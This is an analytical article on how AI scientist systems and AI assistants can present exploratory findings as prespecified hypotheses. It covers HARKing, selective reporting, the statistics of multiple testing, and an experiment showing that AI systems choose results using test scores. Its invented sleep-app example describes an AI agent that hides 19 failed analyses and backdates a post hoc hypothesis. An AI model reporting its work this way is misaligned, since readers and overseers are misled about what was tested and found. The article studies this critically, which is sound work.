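# Post hoc hypotheses and confirmatory framing in AI-written research reports

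## What it means to present exploration as confirmation

Presenting exploration as confirmation means reporting a result found while searching through data as if it came from a test planned beforehand. Scientists have argued about the practice since the 1990s, mostly within psychology, and the concern now extends to AI software. AI scientist systems use language models to carry a study from idea through experiments to a written paper with little or no human help. AI assistants are language models that analyse data or draft text for a study that a person directs. Both can produce a paper that gives a false account of how the study was done, even if every number in it is correct.

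A prespecified hypothesis is one recorded before any human or model saw the results that bear on it. An exploratory finding is a result that suggested its own hypothesis or turned up during a search of the data. Exploratory findings are legitimate, and much of science starts with them, but they need a further test on data that did not suggest them. Held-out data, which the analyst cannot see until the hypothesis and the analysis are final, can provide this test. Confirmatory framing is wording that presents a result as the outcome of a test planned in advance, such as "as predicted" or "we hypothesized that". This wording is misleading when it describes an exploratory finding.

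A hypothesis is post hoc if it was written down after the results came in, however well it fits the earlier literature. A hypothesis that is post hoc for one experiment can still be prespecified for the next, if it is written down before the new results come in.

### HARKing and its variants

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr, in *HARKing* (1998), gave the practice its usual name, an acronym for "hypothesizing after the results are known". He defined it as presenting a post hoc hypothesis, one "based on or informed by one's results", in a research report as though it had come first. The words "informed by" make the definition fairly broad, because they cover narrowing an old hypothesis to the group where it happened to work. FORRT's *HARKing*, a glossary entry from an open-science training network, describes such a case, in which a researcher analyses several subgroups, finds an effect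 in one, and writes an introduction with a hypothesis to match.

The definition does not depend on motive, so a reader can establish that an AI-written paper presents a hypothesis formed after the results as one formed before them without deciding whether a language model can intend to mislead.

Presenting exploration as confirmation covers several practices. In *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, Rubin (2017) sorts them into adding hypotheses that came after the results and dropping hypotheses that came before them. In his example, a researcher expects that expressing prejudice raises self-esteem. She asks some participants to describe their negative feelings about immigrants and others to describe their positive feelings, and self-esteem turns out lower in the negative group. Her article then predicts that prejudice lowers self-esteem and never mentions her original hypothesis. Readers see a successful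 prediction because she has added one hypothesis and dropped another.

Rubin also uses the old analogy of the Texas sharpshooter, who misses the target on a barn wall, rubs it out and paints a new one around the bullet hole, so that any shot can be made to look like a hit. A later article, *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022), distinguishes between constructing a hypothesis after the results are in (CHARKing), retrieving one from the published literature (RHARKing) and suppressing one (SHARKing).

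Openly declaring a post hoc hypothesis is a different matter. An author who writes "we did not expect this, and here is a guess that a new study could test" has, literally, hypothesized after the results were known, and some writers call this THARKing, with a T for transparent. It lacks the false presentation that Kerr's definition requires, and it is the ordinary way to report an exploratory finding honestly. (How much harm the undisclosed kind does is a matter of dispute: Kerr suspected that its costs exceed its benefits but left the question open, and Rubin rejects or doubts the costs that Kerr listed.)

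HARKing often occurs together with p-hacking and fabrication, but it is distinct from both. In p-hacking, a researcher adjusts the analysis until it yields a statistically significant result, for instance by dropping outliers after checking how that affects significance. In HARKing, the researcher changes the stated hypothesis and may leave the analysis as it was. Fabrication means making up data, whereas a HARKed paper can rest on real data and correct arithmetic. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum et al., 2024) follows the common division in which fabrication, falsification and plagiarism count as misconduct, while HARKing and p-hacking belong to a greyer class of "questionable research practices".

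Finally, selective reporting is choosing which analyses to report based on their results, without telling the reader. Fraser, Parker and colleagues (2018), in *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution*, call much the same thing cherry picking and list it separately from both p-hacking and HARKing.

Most AI scientist systems so far work in machine learning, where papers often leave their hypothesis implicit. It is usually that a new method beats an older one on some dataset and by some measure. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), a set of guidelines from the COSEAL research network, asks researchers to define their statistical tests together with the experimental setup, and calls any further test on completed experiments HARKing. Kerr's usage is narrower, since it excludes further tests that are declared as such. But the example in the guidelines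 shows how the problem typically arises. The full dataset shows no significant improvement, so someone tests subsets of it. With 20 subsets and a 5% significance level, one should come out "significant" by chance alone.

### The stages of an AI-run study and the records they leave

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes the workflow of most AI scientist systems as hypothesis generation, experiment execution, paper writing and peer review. Dividing it into idea, experiment, selection and write-up is more useful for working out whether the hypothesis or the result came first. Selection, the choice of which results go forward, is a separate stage because it is where an exploratory finding can become the paper's main claim. Peer review is left out because it comes too late to matter for this purpose.

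At the idea stage, a language model drafts a proposal and saves it in an idea file. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, The AI Scientist. In one version of it, each idea contains a title, a summary of the core hypothesis, a detailed experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. An idea file is close to a record of a prespecified hypothesis if it predates the results and no later step has overwritten it.

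The experiment stage produces code, which shows exactly what an analysis computed and can be rerun by another person. Code is a weaker record of how the analysis changed over time, because a script that a system keeps editing in place preserves only its last state. Some systems also keep earlier attempts. The second version of The AI Scientist stores every attempt separately, with its script, a written plan, any error messages and the performance figures.

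During selection, the system narrows many attempts down to a few. The evidence of this is mainly in the trace log, the time-ordered record of the system's plans, code runs, outputs and messages. The log covers the other stages too, but it is often the only evidence of selection, since a discarded analysis may leave no sign anywhere else.

In the write-up stage of The AI Scientist, a model fills in a blank conference template from the notes and plots of the finished experiments. Readers therefore see the introduction first, but the model writes it after the results, as many human researchers do.

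An AI system can be designed so that its manuscript omits results recorded in its trace log. The experiment prompt printed in *OmniScientist* (2026) contains a "HARKing guard" against promoting weak results, but it also sends failed analyses, even a failed primary analysis, to a list that the manuscript does not mention and that is kept only in the trace.

With an assistant, the records are more scattered. The hypothesis may be in a grant application, in an email or only in the researcher's head. The chat history shows what the researcher asked the model to do, but not what they ran in other software. A model that receives one significant result and a request for an introduction may have no evidence that the plan was different, so the researcher is more clearly responsible for the framing. Systems with fixed human checkpoints fall between the two types. Luo and colleagues mention two in which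 an expert must verify the output after the idea stage, the experiments and the presentation of the results. Such a checkpoint helps against HARKing only if the expert compares the draft with the original idea, rather than just checking that the draft is sound.

### An invented example: the sleep app

In an invented example, an AI scientist system (the "agent") plans to test whether a sleep app improves memory in 240 adults. The main test gives p = 0.41, which means that if the app did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such studies. This is well above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The agent then runs 19 more analyses on other outcomes and subgroups, for a total of 20. One of them, in women over 50, gives p = 0.02.

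The introduction of the finished paper presents it as a prediction that the app will improve memory in women over 50 and gives a hormonal reason, though the study measured no hormones. The results section reports only that analysis, and the other 19 appear nowhere in the paper.

| Stage | Record | What the record contains in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Idea file | A hypothesis about adults in general and one main test; nothing about women, age or hormones |
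| Experiment | Code | Scripts for all 20 analyses |
| Selection | Trace log | The main test at p = 0.41, the 19 later analyses in order, and the choice of the one at p = 0.02 |
| Write-up | Manuscript | One prediction, one test, p = 0.02 and a hormonal explanation |

The paper has three faults. First, it presents an exploratory finding as a prespecified hypothesis, which is the kind of HARKing where a hypothesis is invented after the results are known. Second, it omits 19 analyses because of their results, which is selective reporting. The main test is among them, so the original hypothesis about adults disappears too. Third, it presents the hormonal story as the basis for the prediction, but that story is a post hoc explanation, which the agent wrote after seeing the result to account for it.

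These faults can occur separately, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. An author could delete the words "we predicted" and still hide the other 19 analyses, or list all 20 and still present a theory about hormones as the original reason for looking at older women. Nobody fabricated anything here. Whether the search counts as p-hacking depends on how broadly the term is defined, since the agent never adjusted any single analysis to push its p-value below the threshold. A reader who recomputed the p-value for women over 50 would get 0.02 and find nothing wrong.

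### How often human researchers do it

Human authors also write papers like this one, and their rate is a necessary baseline for judging AI systems. Rubin's 2017 article collects six surveys, mostly of psychologists, in which between 27% and 58% of respondents admitted to HARKing at least once, with a mean of 43%. The lowest figure comes from 2,155 psychologists in the United States and the highest from 1,166 personality and social psychologists in several countries. The surveys used different questions. In one, with 53 respondents, the question was only whether any hypothesis had changed between the end of data collection and publication, so an author who had disclosed the change could also answer yes.

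Researchers in other fields report similar behavior. Fraser and colleagues surveyed 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists, and 51% said they had at least once reported an unexpected finding as if they had hypothesized it from the start. Schneider and colleagues asked only about recent publications, and 47% of respondents in Denmark and 49% in four other countries admitted to HARKing in confirmatory quantitative studies. Their response rates were low (22% in Denmark and 4% elsewhere), so the people who answered may not resemble those who did not.

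These percentages count people, so a researcher who used a practice once in thirty papers counts as much as one who uses it every time. In the ecology survey, hardly anyone reported using any of the questionable practices frequently. Schneider and colleagues therefore also calculated a prevalence, multiplying the share of respondents who admit a practice by how often those respondents say they use it. Across their 25 practices, prevalence was roughly a third of the share admitting use. If HARKing followed that average (it may not), it would affect about one in six recent quantitative papers. *Questionable research practices in student final theses* suggests a similar magnitude. Its survey asked students about one specific project, and HARKing was one of only three practices with a rate of 15% or higher.

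Self-reported rates are probably too low, because people underreport behavior they consider undesirable. Comparing preregistrations with published articles gives much higher rates. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations, which are time-stamped records of hypotheses and analysis plans made before the results are known, with the articles that followed. The article omitted a hypothesis in 52% of the studies, added one in 57%, and changed the direction of one in 18%. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* examined 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. The preregistration contained no hypothesis for 80 of them and a different hypothesis for another 13.

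Some of these mismatches are innocent, because an article can openly declare an added hypothesis and an author can hold a hypothesis in advance without registering it. The document figures are therefore probably closer to an upper bound on undisclosed HARKing in those samples, and the self-reports closer to a lower bound. An audit of AI-written work counts papers or runs, so it should be compared with human rates per paper or per project, which range from about 15% in the student theses to 69% (93 of 134 articles) in sports science, depending on the method. The familiar 43% isn't comparable because it is the share of researchers who have ever HARKed.

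## How much an undisclosed search weakens a finding

How much an undisclosed search weakens a finding depends on how easily the search could have produced a significant result by chance and how plausible the claim was beforehand. A reader who knows the number of analyses can calculate the first and try a few values for the second. Surveys and audits show how often papers present exploration as confirmation, but not how much less a reader should believe any one of them.

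### The chance of at least one false positive

The significance threshold, α, is the chance that a test of an effect that does not exist comes out significant anyway. At the usual α of 0.05, such a test correctly finds nothing with probability 0.95. Now suppose someone runs k tests that are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. All k find nothing with probability (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

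1 − (1 − α)^k

An agent that runs 20 independent analyses on pure noise, each tested at the 0.05 level, has a 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64 probability of finding at least one statistically significant result.

The 20 tests in the sleep-app example aren't really independent. They all use the same 240 adults, the women over 50 also belong to any analysis of women in general, and two memory scores from the same person tend to move together. Positive correlation of this kind lowers the 64%. In the extreme case, where all 20 tests are copies of one another, the chance falls back to 5%. If the 20 tests carried about as much information as eight independent ones, it would be 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%. (Negative correlation works the other way and can push the chance above 64%.)

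Correlation between tests makes false positives cluster, so more searches produce none and a few produce several at once. The average is still one in 20 tests. The clustering can mislead a reader, because three significant results on related memory scores look like corroboration.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests the threshold becomes 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and the sleep app's p = 0.02 is eight times too large. The correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they overlap.

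If the app did nothing and the 20 tests were independent, 33% of such searches (1 − 0.98^20) would find a p-value at least as low as the paper's 0.02. Overlap between the analyses would lower that figure, but even three independent tests would give 5.9% (1 − 0.98^3). The figure falls below 5% only if the 20 analyses amount to no more than two independent tests, which is hard to believe of a search across different outcomes and subgroups.

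### The chance that the claim is true

None of this gives the chance that the claim is true, which is what most readers want to know. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, estimated that chance from three inputs: the prior (the chance that the claim was true before the study), the power (the chance that the study detects a real effect) and α. Suppose 1,000 claims, each with a prior of 10%, are tested once, as planned, with 80% power.

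- 100 claims are true, and 80 of these come out significant.
- 900 claims are false, and 45 of these come out significant by chance.
- Of the 125 significant results, 80 are true, which is 64%.

If R is the prior odds (here 1 to 9) and 1 − β is the power, the chance is (1 − β)R / ((1 − β)R + α). Its value here matches the 64% chance of a false positive in 20 tests only by coincidence.

Suppose each claim gets 20 independent tests and the author reports a success if any of them is significant. Ioannidis worked out this case for separate teams pursuing the same question, but the arithmetic is the same for one agent. A true claim has a 20% chance of failing each test and would have to fail all 20, so practically all 100 true claims produce a success. So do 64% of the 900 false claims, or 577. Only 100 of the 677 successes, or 14.8%, are therefore true. More power cannot meaningfully raise this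 figure, because the true claims already succeed almost every time.

A planned significant result multiplies the prior odds by power divided by α, which is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16. The best of 20 multiplies them by 1 / 0.64, or about 1.6. These factors don't depend on the prior, so a reader who thinks 10% is too high or too low can apply them to a different one. With a prior of 50%, for example, a planned result is true 94% of the time and the best of 20 is true 61% of the time.

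| Analyses tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Factor by which a success multiplies the odds | Chance the claim is true (10% prior) | Same, after one success on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16 | 64% | 97% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 33% | 89% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 22% | 82% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 15% | 73% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 10% | 64% |

The last column adds one new test, with the same power and threshold, on data not used in the search. For the best of 20, the new test passes 80 of the 100 true claims and 5% of the 577 false ones, which is 29, so about 73% of the 109 claims that pass are true. After 100 analyses, the original success provides essentially no evidence, and the support for the claim comes from the new test. If a best-of-20 claim fails the new test, its probability of being true falls from 15% to under 4%.

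Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to repeated significant results. With prior odds of 1 to 10 and 80% power, a claim is about 90% likely to be true if at least three of ten studies find a significant result. This holds only if researchers report the failures too and the later studies test exactly the same finding. As a warning that claims often fail to replicate, they cite a survey in which only six of 166 genetic associations studied three or more times replicated consistently.

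Readers often don't know how many analyses were run. Ioannidis has a second formula for this situation. Its term u is the share of analyses that should have counted as failures but that authors report as findings anyway, through selective reporting, post hoc subgroups and similar practices. If u is 10%, the probability that a finding from a planned test is true falls from 64% to 39%. If u is 30%, it falls to 22%.

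### One claim or twenty

The 15% figure assumes that all 20 tests address one claim with a 10% prior. In a paper that shares its main title, *HARKing*, with Kerr's, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni shows that the figure is higher if the 20 tests address 20 different hypotheses, each with its own 10% prior. On average, two of the 20 hypotheses are true and yield 1.6 significant results, while the 18 false ones yield 0.9. A significant hypothesis picked at random is then true in 1.6 cases out of 2.5, which is 64% again. The one with the lowest p-value is even more likely to be true.

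So choosing a hypothesis after the results does no harm in itself to the share of findings that are true. In Mohseni's analysis the harm comes from a difference in priors. Researchers who choose in advance use what they know about the field, and their first choice is usually more plausible than a hypothesis that the data happened to throw up. When a reader takes the second kind for the first, they start from too high a prior. (If researchers' judgment were worse than chance, choosing afterwards would actually be better, and Mohseni thinks this can happen in fields with little theory.)

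If the question is whether the sleep app improves memory at all, and a success in any of the 20 analyses would have counted as a yes, then all 20 address one claim. The 15% figure then applies, or perhaps 25% if the overlapping tests are equivalent to eight independent ones. Even these figures are generous to the paper, because they assume we know only that at least one test succeeded, when according to the log the other 19 failed. If the app worked for everyone and each test had 80% power, about 16 of the 20 should have succeeded.

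If the claim is only about women over 50, it needs its own prior, and 10% looks too high. Nobody proposed this effect until the main test had failed, and that test included the same women. The subgroup test also has less power because it includes fewer people. With a prior of 2% and power of 30%, 1,000 such claims produce 6 true positives and 49 false ones, so the chance that the finding is true is about 11%. Both readings of the study leave about the same level of doubt.

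The agent's behavior matches a pattern that Mohseni calls fallback HARKing, in which a researcher tests the most promising hypothesis first and searches the less promising ones only if it fails. He shows that under this pattern a stricter significance threshold can increase the share of false findings, because the first hypothesis fails more often and researchers then turn to the others more often. A journal that demanded p < 0.005 without asking how many analyses the authors ran could therefore make its published findings less reliable.

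All these percentages are rough, and I trust the comparison between the table's rows more than any single entry. Goodman and Greenland's 2007 critique of Ioannidis, also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, objected that his model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. The basic formula does treat every significant result alike, so p = 0.00001 shifts the odds no more than p = 0.049. The framework also sorts hypotheses into true and false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out, but a real app might improve memory by an amount too small to matter.

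### Whether the date of the hypothesis matters

Kerr listed twelve possible harms of HARKing, and those that bear on evidence are of two kinds. HARKing hides failed predictions, so other researchers never learn what didn't work. It also misstates the strength of the findings that remain. If a false positive prompts a hypothesis and the author admits this, readers know that the hypothesis depends on that one result and may fail if the result does. If the author presents it as a prediction, readers don't get that warning, and they can build a theory on an effect that doesn't exist.

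Kerr also worried about unjustified "statistical license". A one-sided test covers an effect in only one direction and halves the p-value if the result goes that way, so p = 0.08 becomes p = 0.04. This is fair if the researcher chose the direction in advance. A researcher who picks the direction after seeing the result has a false-positive rate of 10%, not 5%.

Rubin replies that the timing of a hypothesis is not itself evidence for or against it. In his example, a study finds that students who eat an apple every day are in a better mood. The researcher then searches the literature, learns that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it, and writes an introduction that derives the prediction from those two facts. Readers can judge how plausible the derivation is without looking at the result, then use the result to adjust their view. These two steps use separate information, and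 they would be the same if the researcher had searched the literature before running the study.

Rubin rules out using a result twice, once to make a hypothesis plausible and again to confirm it. Philosophers call this requirement "use novelty", and it would count against a hypothesis supported only by the result. But by Rubin's account, most HARKed papers offer independent reasons for their hypotheses because journals expect them, and readers can see when those reasons are poor.

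Rubin makes the same point with his version of the Texas sharpshooter. A shooter named Jane misses on a windy day, and someone then proposes that she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind. The position of the bullet hole gives this idea some support, even though it was proposed after the shot. Rubin adds that we would want to see her shoot again, on both windy and calm days.

Kerr anticipated part of this defence. He accepted that readers could in principle estimate how plausible a hypothesis was without the new result, but thought hindsight bias may make it "difficult or even impossible" to do so fairly once they know the result. Rubin answers that the bias may distort private beliefs, but readers can still inspect the published reasons. This answer works only if readers can tell when those reasons are weak. A writer who knows the result can search the literature for whatever supports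 it and leave out the rest, and readers see only the selection. With a language model, such a search takes almost no effort, as the mass-produced finance papers discussed later illustrate.

Rubin's view of selection is closer to Kerr's than it first appears. He too distinguishes hiding when a hypothesis was formed from hiding which tests were run, and he considers it biased to suppress hypotheses that bear on the conclusion. For example, after seeing the data, a researcher could form the hypothesis that gender affects performance in algebra or calculus and not disclose the timing, but report both tests and use a significance threshold of 0.025 for each. Rubin calls this researcher an "honest hunter", a term he borrows from the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo.

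He does, however, limit when such corrections are needed. If a study tests whether mathematics performance varies with gender, age and social class, each link would have its own explanation, and he sees no reason to correct for three tests unless the researcher claims that at least one of the three matters. By that standard, the sleep-app authors could say that they tested one hypothesis about women over 50 and need no correction. I don't find this convincing when nobody held the hypothesis until the search produced it. The agent would have written up any of the 20 results, so it was in effect claiming that at least one of them would hold.

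The date of a hypothesis can also be a clue to what else an author has hidden. Rubin reanalysed a survey of 217 German psychologists to check whether HARKing correlates with other questionable practices. Most correlations were close to zero. The three clear ones were with leaving out some of the outcomes measured (0.35), reporting only the studies that "worked" (0.28) and deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect on the results (0.26). Rubin takes this as limited support for Kerr's fear of a slippery slope, and notes that each practice can be justified in some cases. But all three are forms of selection, so a reader who finds a backdated hypothesis has some reason to ask about unreported analyses.

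### Chen's case for theorizing after the data

In *Optimal Post-Hoc Theorizing*, Andrew Chen (2025), an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, goes further than Rubin and argues that looking at the data first is often the better policy. His model contains a set of ideas, such as investment strategies. Each has a true quality that nobody can see and a measured quality, which is the true quality plus random noise. Researchers can report only one idea, and readers want the best one. Theory rules out some of the ideas. A researcher who theorizes first picks at random from those that remain, while one who theorizes afterwards picks the one that measured best.

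Choosing the idea with the best measurement finds better ideas, but it also overstates their quality, because it favors ideas whose scores were raised by noise. Suppose 100 ideas remain, with an average true quality of zero, and both true quality and noise have a standard deviation of 1. The best-measured idea will measure about 3.5 and have a true quality of about 1.8. The reported quality is then about twice the true quality, but the idea is still far better than a random pick, which would average zero. Chen compares this to tuning language models on common benchmarks, which inflates their scores on those benchmarks but also tends to improve the models.

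A fuller version of the model includes good and bad theories, and readers who notice only results above some hurdle. In this version, committing in advance has an advantage that Chen calls Darwinian Learning. Bad theories usually fail to predict results in advance, so more of the published ideas come from good theories. Theorizing afterwards has a different advantage, Statistical Learning, because seeing the data improves the ideas. Chen's main result is that theorizing afterwards yields better published ideas exactly when Statistical Learning is the larger effect.

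Which one is larger depends on the field. In one simulation with noisy data, where good theories could eliminate the worst 98% of ideas in advance and bad theories could eliminate none, theorizing after seeing the data lowered the quality of published ideas by 30%. Theorizing before or after made no difference when good theories could eliminate only the worst 75%, and below that it was better to look at the data first. Larger datasets also favor looking first, because they contain less noise. Chen believes that modern economics has huge datasets and theories of fairly even quality, and concludes that, for a literature whose main goal is the best ideas, "Pre-analysis plans should not be followed."

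Chen states two important limits to the argument. He assumes that theories rule something out and that someone eventually tests the chosen idea on later data. He also accepts that theorizing first is the right policy if the goal is an unbiased estimate. A reader who wants to know whether the sleep app works, and how well, needs an unbiased estimate. The study is also small and noisy, which is where Statistical Learning is weakest. Women over 50 may still be the most promising group for a follow-up study, but this one probably overestimates their improvement.

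In the model, a researcher also gains nothing by hiding the search. A researcher can disclose that an idea was the best of 100, and readers can then discount the estimate accordingly.

### Prediction, accommodation and severe tests

This dispute reflects an old philosophical question about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a fact than from accommodating one, which means being built to fit a fact already known. Both approaches have led to great successes. Mendeleev predicted undiscovered elements, and Planck arrived at his law of radiation by fitting known measurements.

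Some philosophers, including Carl Hempel and Imre Lakatos, have held that it makes no difference whether a hypothesis comes before or after the data. Chen derives a version of this view from his simpler model. If many researchers each commit to an idea in advance but the public hears only about the strongest result, the public learns no more than if one researcher had looked at everything and picked that result. Prespecification by each researcher doesn't help readers if the results are then selected for strength. The same applies to an AI system that writes a sealed plan for each of 20 studies and then publishes only one.

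The philosopher Patrick Maher argued in the late 1980s that prediction matters because someone who keeps making correct predictions probably has a reliable method, whereas anyone can fit a hypothesis to facts that are already in. Chen's Darwinian Learning rests on the same insight. Maher concluded that the hypotheses behind such predictions are also more likely to be true, but Chen shows that this doesn't always follow. For an AI scientist system, the argument implies that its record of predictions across many studies, including the failed ones, is better evidence than one success.

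Mayo argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a severe test, one that would reliably have exposed an error in the hypothesis if there had been one. A single planned test of a useless app would correctly find nothing 95% of the time. Running 20 independent tests and reporting any success would find nothing only 36% of the time, so it is a poor way to detect a useless app, even though the one test that appears in the paper looks just like a planned one.

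Mohseni objects that severity doesn't measure what share of findings are true. In a field where every hypothesis is false, even the most severe tests produce only false findings. That is correct. Severity instead describes how well a study probed its claim, and a reader can assess that without guessing a prior. The reader does need a prior to estimate the chance that the claim is true.

### What a reader needs to know on any of these views

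The number of analyses matters to everyone in this debate. It determines which row of the table applies, the Bonferroni threshold and the severity of the procedure, and a reader who accepts Chen's argument needs it to decide how far to discount the estimate. The count should include every analysis that could have become the headline, which for the sleep app means all 20, and not only those the authors regard as tests of the final hypothesis.

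A reader also needs to know whether the claim was tested on the same data that suggested it. If it was, it has not yet been independently tested, no matter how old the theory is. Rubin would give the original data some weight where the theory has separate support, but even he would want the claim tested again on new data.

Finally, how much an undisclosed search weakens a finding depends on what the theory ruled out. If it ruled out nothing, Chen's model breaks down and the test can't be severe, because every outcome would have fit the theory. One way to check is to ask what the authors would have written if the effect had appeared in a different group. If the sleep-app agent could have produced an equally plausible hormonal explanation for men under 30, its explanation adds nothing to the case for an effect in women over 50.

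## Where automated research systems select results and rewrite the question

An automated research system usually writes down a hypothesis before it runs any experiments, so in principle anyone can compare that hypothesis with the finished paper. The paper can depart from the hypothesis when the software later searches through experiments, picks a result to build on, or drafts an introduction once it has the results. The developers of The AI Scientist and OmniScientist have described their systems in enough detail to show where this can happen. An outside group has also tested how two systems choose among results.

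### From idea file to introduction in The AI Scientist

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built The AI Scientist with researchers at the universities of Oxford and British Columbia. The system does machine learning research, where the experiments run entirely on a computer. The first version extended code that people supplied. Yamada, Lange and colleagues introduced the second version in *THE AI SCIENTIST-v2*. It writes its own code, and one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop. Lu and colleagues later described both versions in *Nature*.

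Version 2 first drafts a proposal, similar to a paper's abstract, that sets out a problem, a new method and the expected outcome, so the idea file contains a prediction. But Yamada and colleagues list "hypothesis refinement" among the steps the system carries out by itself, so the prediction can change during the run.

The experiments then go through four stages. The system gets a basic prototype working, tunes its settings, carries out the main research plan, and runs an ablation study, removing or varying components to see which ones matter. Each stage has its own tree search, in which each node is one attempt. The system expands several nodes at a time, either to repair failed attempts or to improve ones that worked.

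The system uses a language model (GPT-4o in the *Nature* version) to choose which working attempt to improve, based on factors such as performance metrics, training curves and plot quality. At the end of each stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the root of the next tree, and the system does not develop the others further.

This is a sensible way to find working code, but it means the main experiment builds on the attempts whose earlier results looked good. Whether that biases the final numbers depends on which results the model is given. Machine learning researchers normally split their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of a method, and a test set that they use once, at the end. The test score stays unbiased as long as it isn't used to choose between versions. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Yamada and colleagues describe a rule that withholds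 test scores from the model when it selects attempts.

As a safeguard, the system reruns the chosen experiment after each stage with different random seeds (the numbers that set the random parts of training) and reports the mean and standard deviation. This removes much of the advantage of an attempt that was chosen because of a lucky seed. If the reruns use the same data, they don't correct for a method that happens to suit that particular test set.

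The model already has the results when it drafts the paper, and it revises the draft over several rounds. Neither account describes a step that compares the finished introduction with the original idea file, so whether the paper states the hypothesis accurately depends on what the model writes.

Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer that scores a manuscript from its PDF. Its scores rose as the tree search grew towards 30 nodes, and the researchers conclude that more computing produces better papers. That may well be true, but a larger tree also contains more results to choose from, and scores based only on the PDF can't distinguish better research from heavier selection of results.

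### The workshop paper that passed peer review

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop for negative results and unexpected findings at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers gave one of the papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, which would have been enough for acceptance. The team withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

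People did much of the selecting. The system generated about 40 ideas, and the team chose three. The system then produced several complete manuscripts for each idea by running it with different seeds, and the team picked the best one. No one edited the text, code or figures. The developers compare this selection to a professor deciding which student's work is ready to submit, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it does so. The result answers that question, but it isn't a success rate of one in three, because the real denominator includes every manuscript the team passed over.

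The two accounts give slightly different criteria for choosing the manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues cite overall coherence and scientific quality, while Lu and colleagues list fit with the workshop's topic, correct code and correct formatting. The criteria Lu and colleagues list leave less room for choosing by results.

The accepted paper is a useful case because Yamada and colleagues published the idea behind it. The idea was that adding a penalty term during training would improve compositional generalization in neural networks, which is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In the experiments, the penalty term produced no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. The title changed from "Enhancing Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks via Compositional Regularization" to one about "unexpected obstacles", but the paper kept the original prediction and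 reported that it had failed, so its account of the order of events is true on this central point.

Less of the planned testing made it into the paper. The idea file proposed comparisons with rival methods and tests on two standard benchmarks (SCAN and COGS), a task that turns sentences into formal queries, and machine translation. The paper's experiments used synthetic arithmetic expressions. The workshop's reviewers then asked for tests on other tasks, which the plan had included.

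Because of the venue, this case also provides little evidence of how the same system would write up a failed prediction for a conference that prefers improvements. The prompt that generated the ideas included the workshop's theme, and the writing prompts included guidelines for its format. The workshop was looking for results such as failed predictions, so neither the system nor the people choosing manuscripts had a reason to present one as a success.

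One of the paper's errors favoured its report of a negative result. When the developers checked the paper, they found a figure in which a model with an attention mechanism (a component that weighs different parts of the input) clearly beat the plain model, although the text claimed otherwise. This may be simple carelessness. They also found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%, which undermines the results, whether positive or negative.

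### An experiment with reversed test scores

Luo and colleagues tested the selection step directly in Agent Laboratory, an open-source system that takes a study from literature review to written report, and in version 2 of The AI Scientist. The task was to work out whether sequences of coloured shapes obey a hidden rule. The researchers invented this task so that it could not have appeared in any language model's training data.

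The experiment had three steps.

1. Each system carried out complete research projects and logged every attempt. From each of 20 projects, the researchers took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data.
2. They made a copy of each set and reversed the test scores. The candidate that was best on training and validation data now had the worst test score, and the worst candidate had the best one.
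3. They gave both sets to the system's own selection mechanism and recorded which candidate it chose. They did this ten times per project, for a total of 200 trials with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

If a system ignored test scores, its choices would be about the same in both conditions. They weren't.

| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
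|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, version 2 chose the worst candidate in almost half the trials, though it had never done so before. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. Version 2 shows its model all five candidates at once, which may make the highest test score easier to spot, while Agent Laboratory scores each candidate separately from 0 to 1.

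It is understandable for a model that can see all the scores to pick the candidate with the highest test score. A method with excellent training scores and a poor test score looks as if it has memorized its training data, and many human researchers would reject it too. The mistake is to show the test scores to the system that chooses. A more capable language model might therefore make the same choice, but a developer could prevent it by withholding those scores until the choice is made.

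The 200 trials per condition are ten repeats on each of 20 projects rather than 200 independent observations, so the very small p-values that Luo and colleagues report overstate the evidence. The shifts are large enough that this hardly matters. A bigger limit is that real projects rarely contain candidates whose test scores run opposite to everything else. The experiment shows that test scores drive the choice, but it doesn't measure how much this inflates the results of an ordinary paper.

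A rough calculation gives an idea of the size. Suppose five methods are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%. The luckiest of the five will score about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. On a test set of 10,000 examples, the size that Luo and colleagues used, that is about half a percentage point. On a test set of 100 examples it is nearly five points, which could easily pass for a real improvement. (The inflation is smaller if the methods tend to make the same mistakes.)

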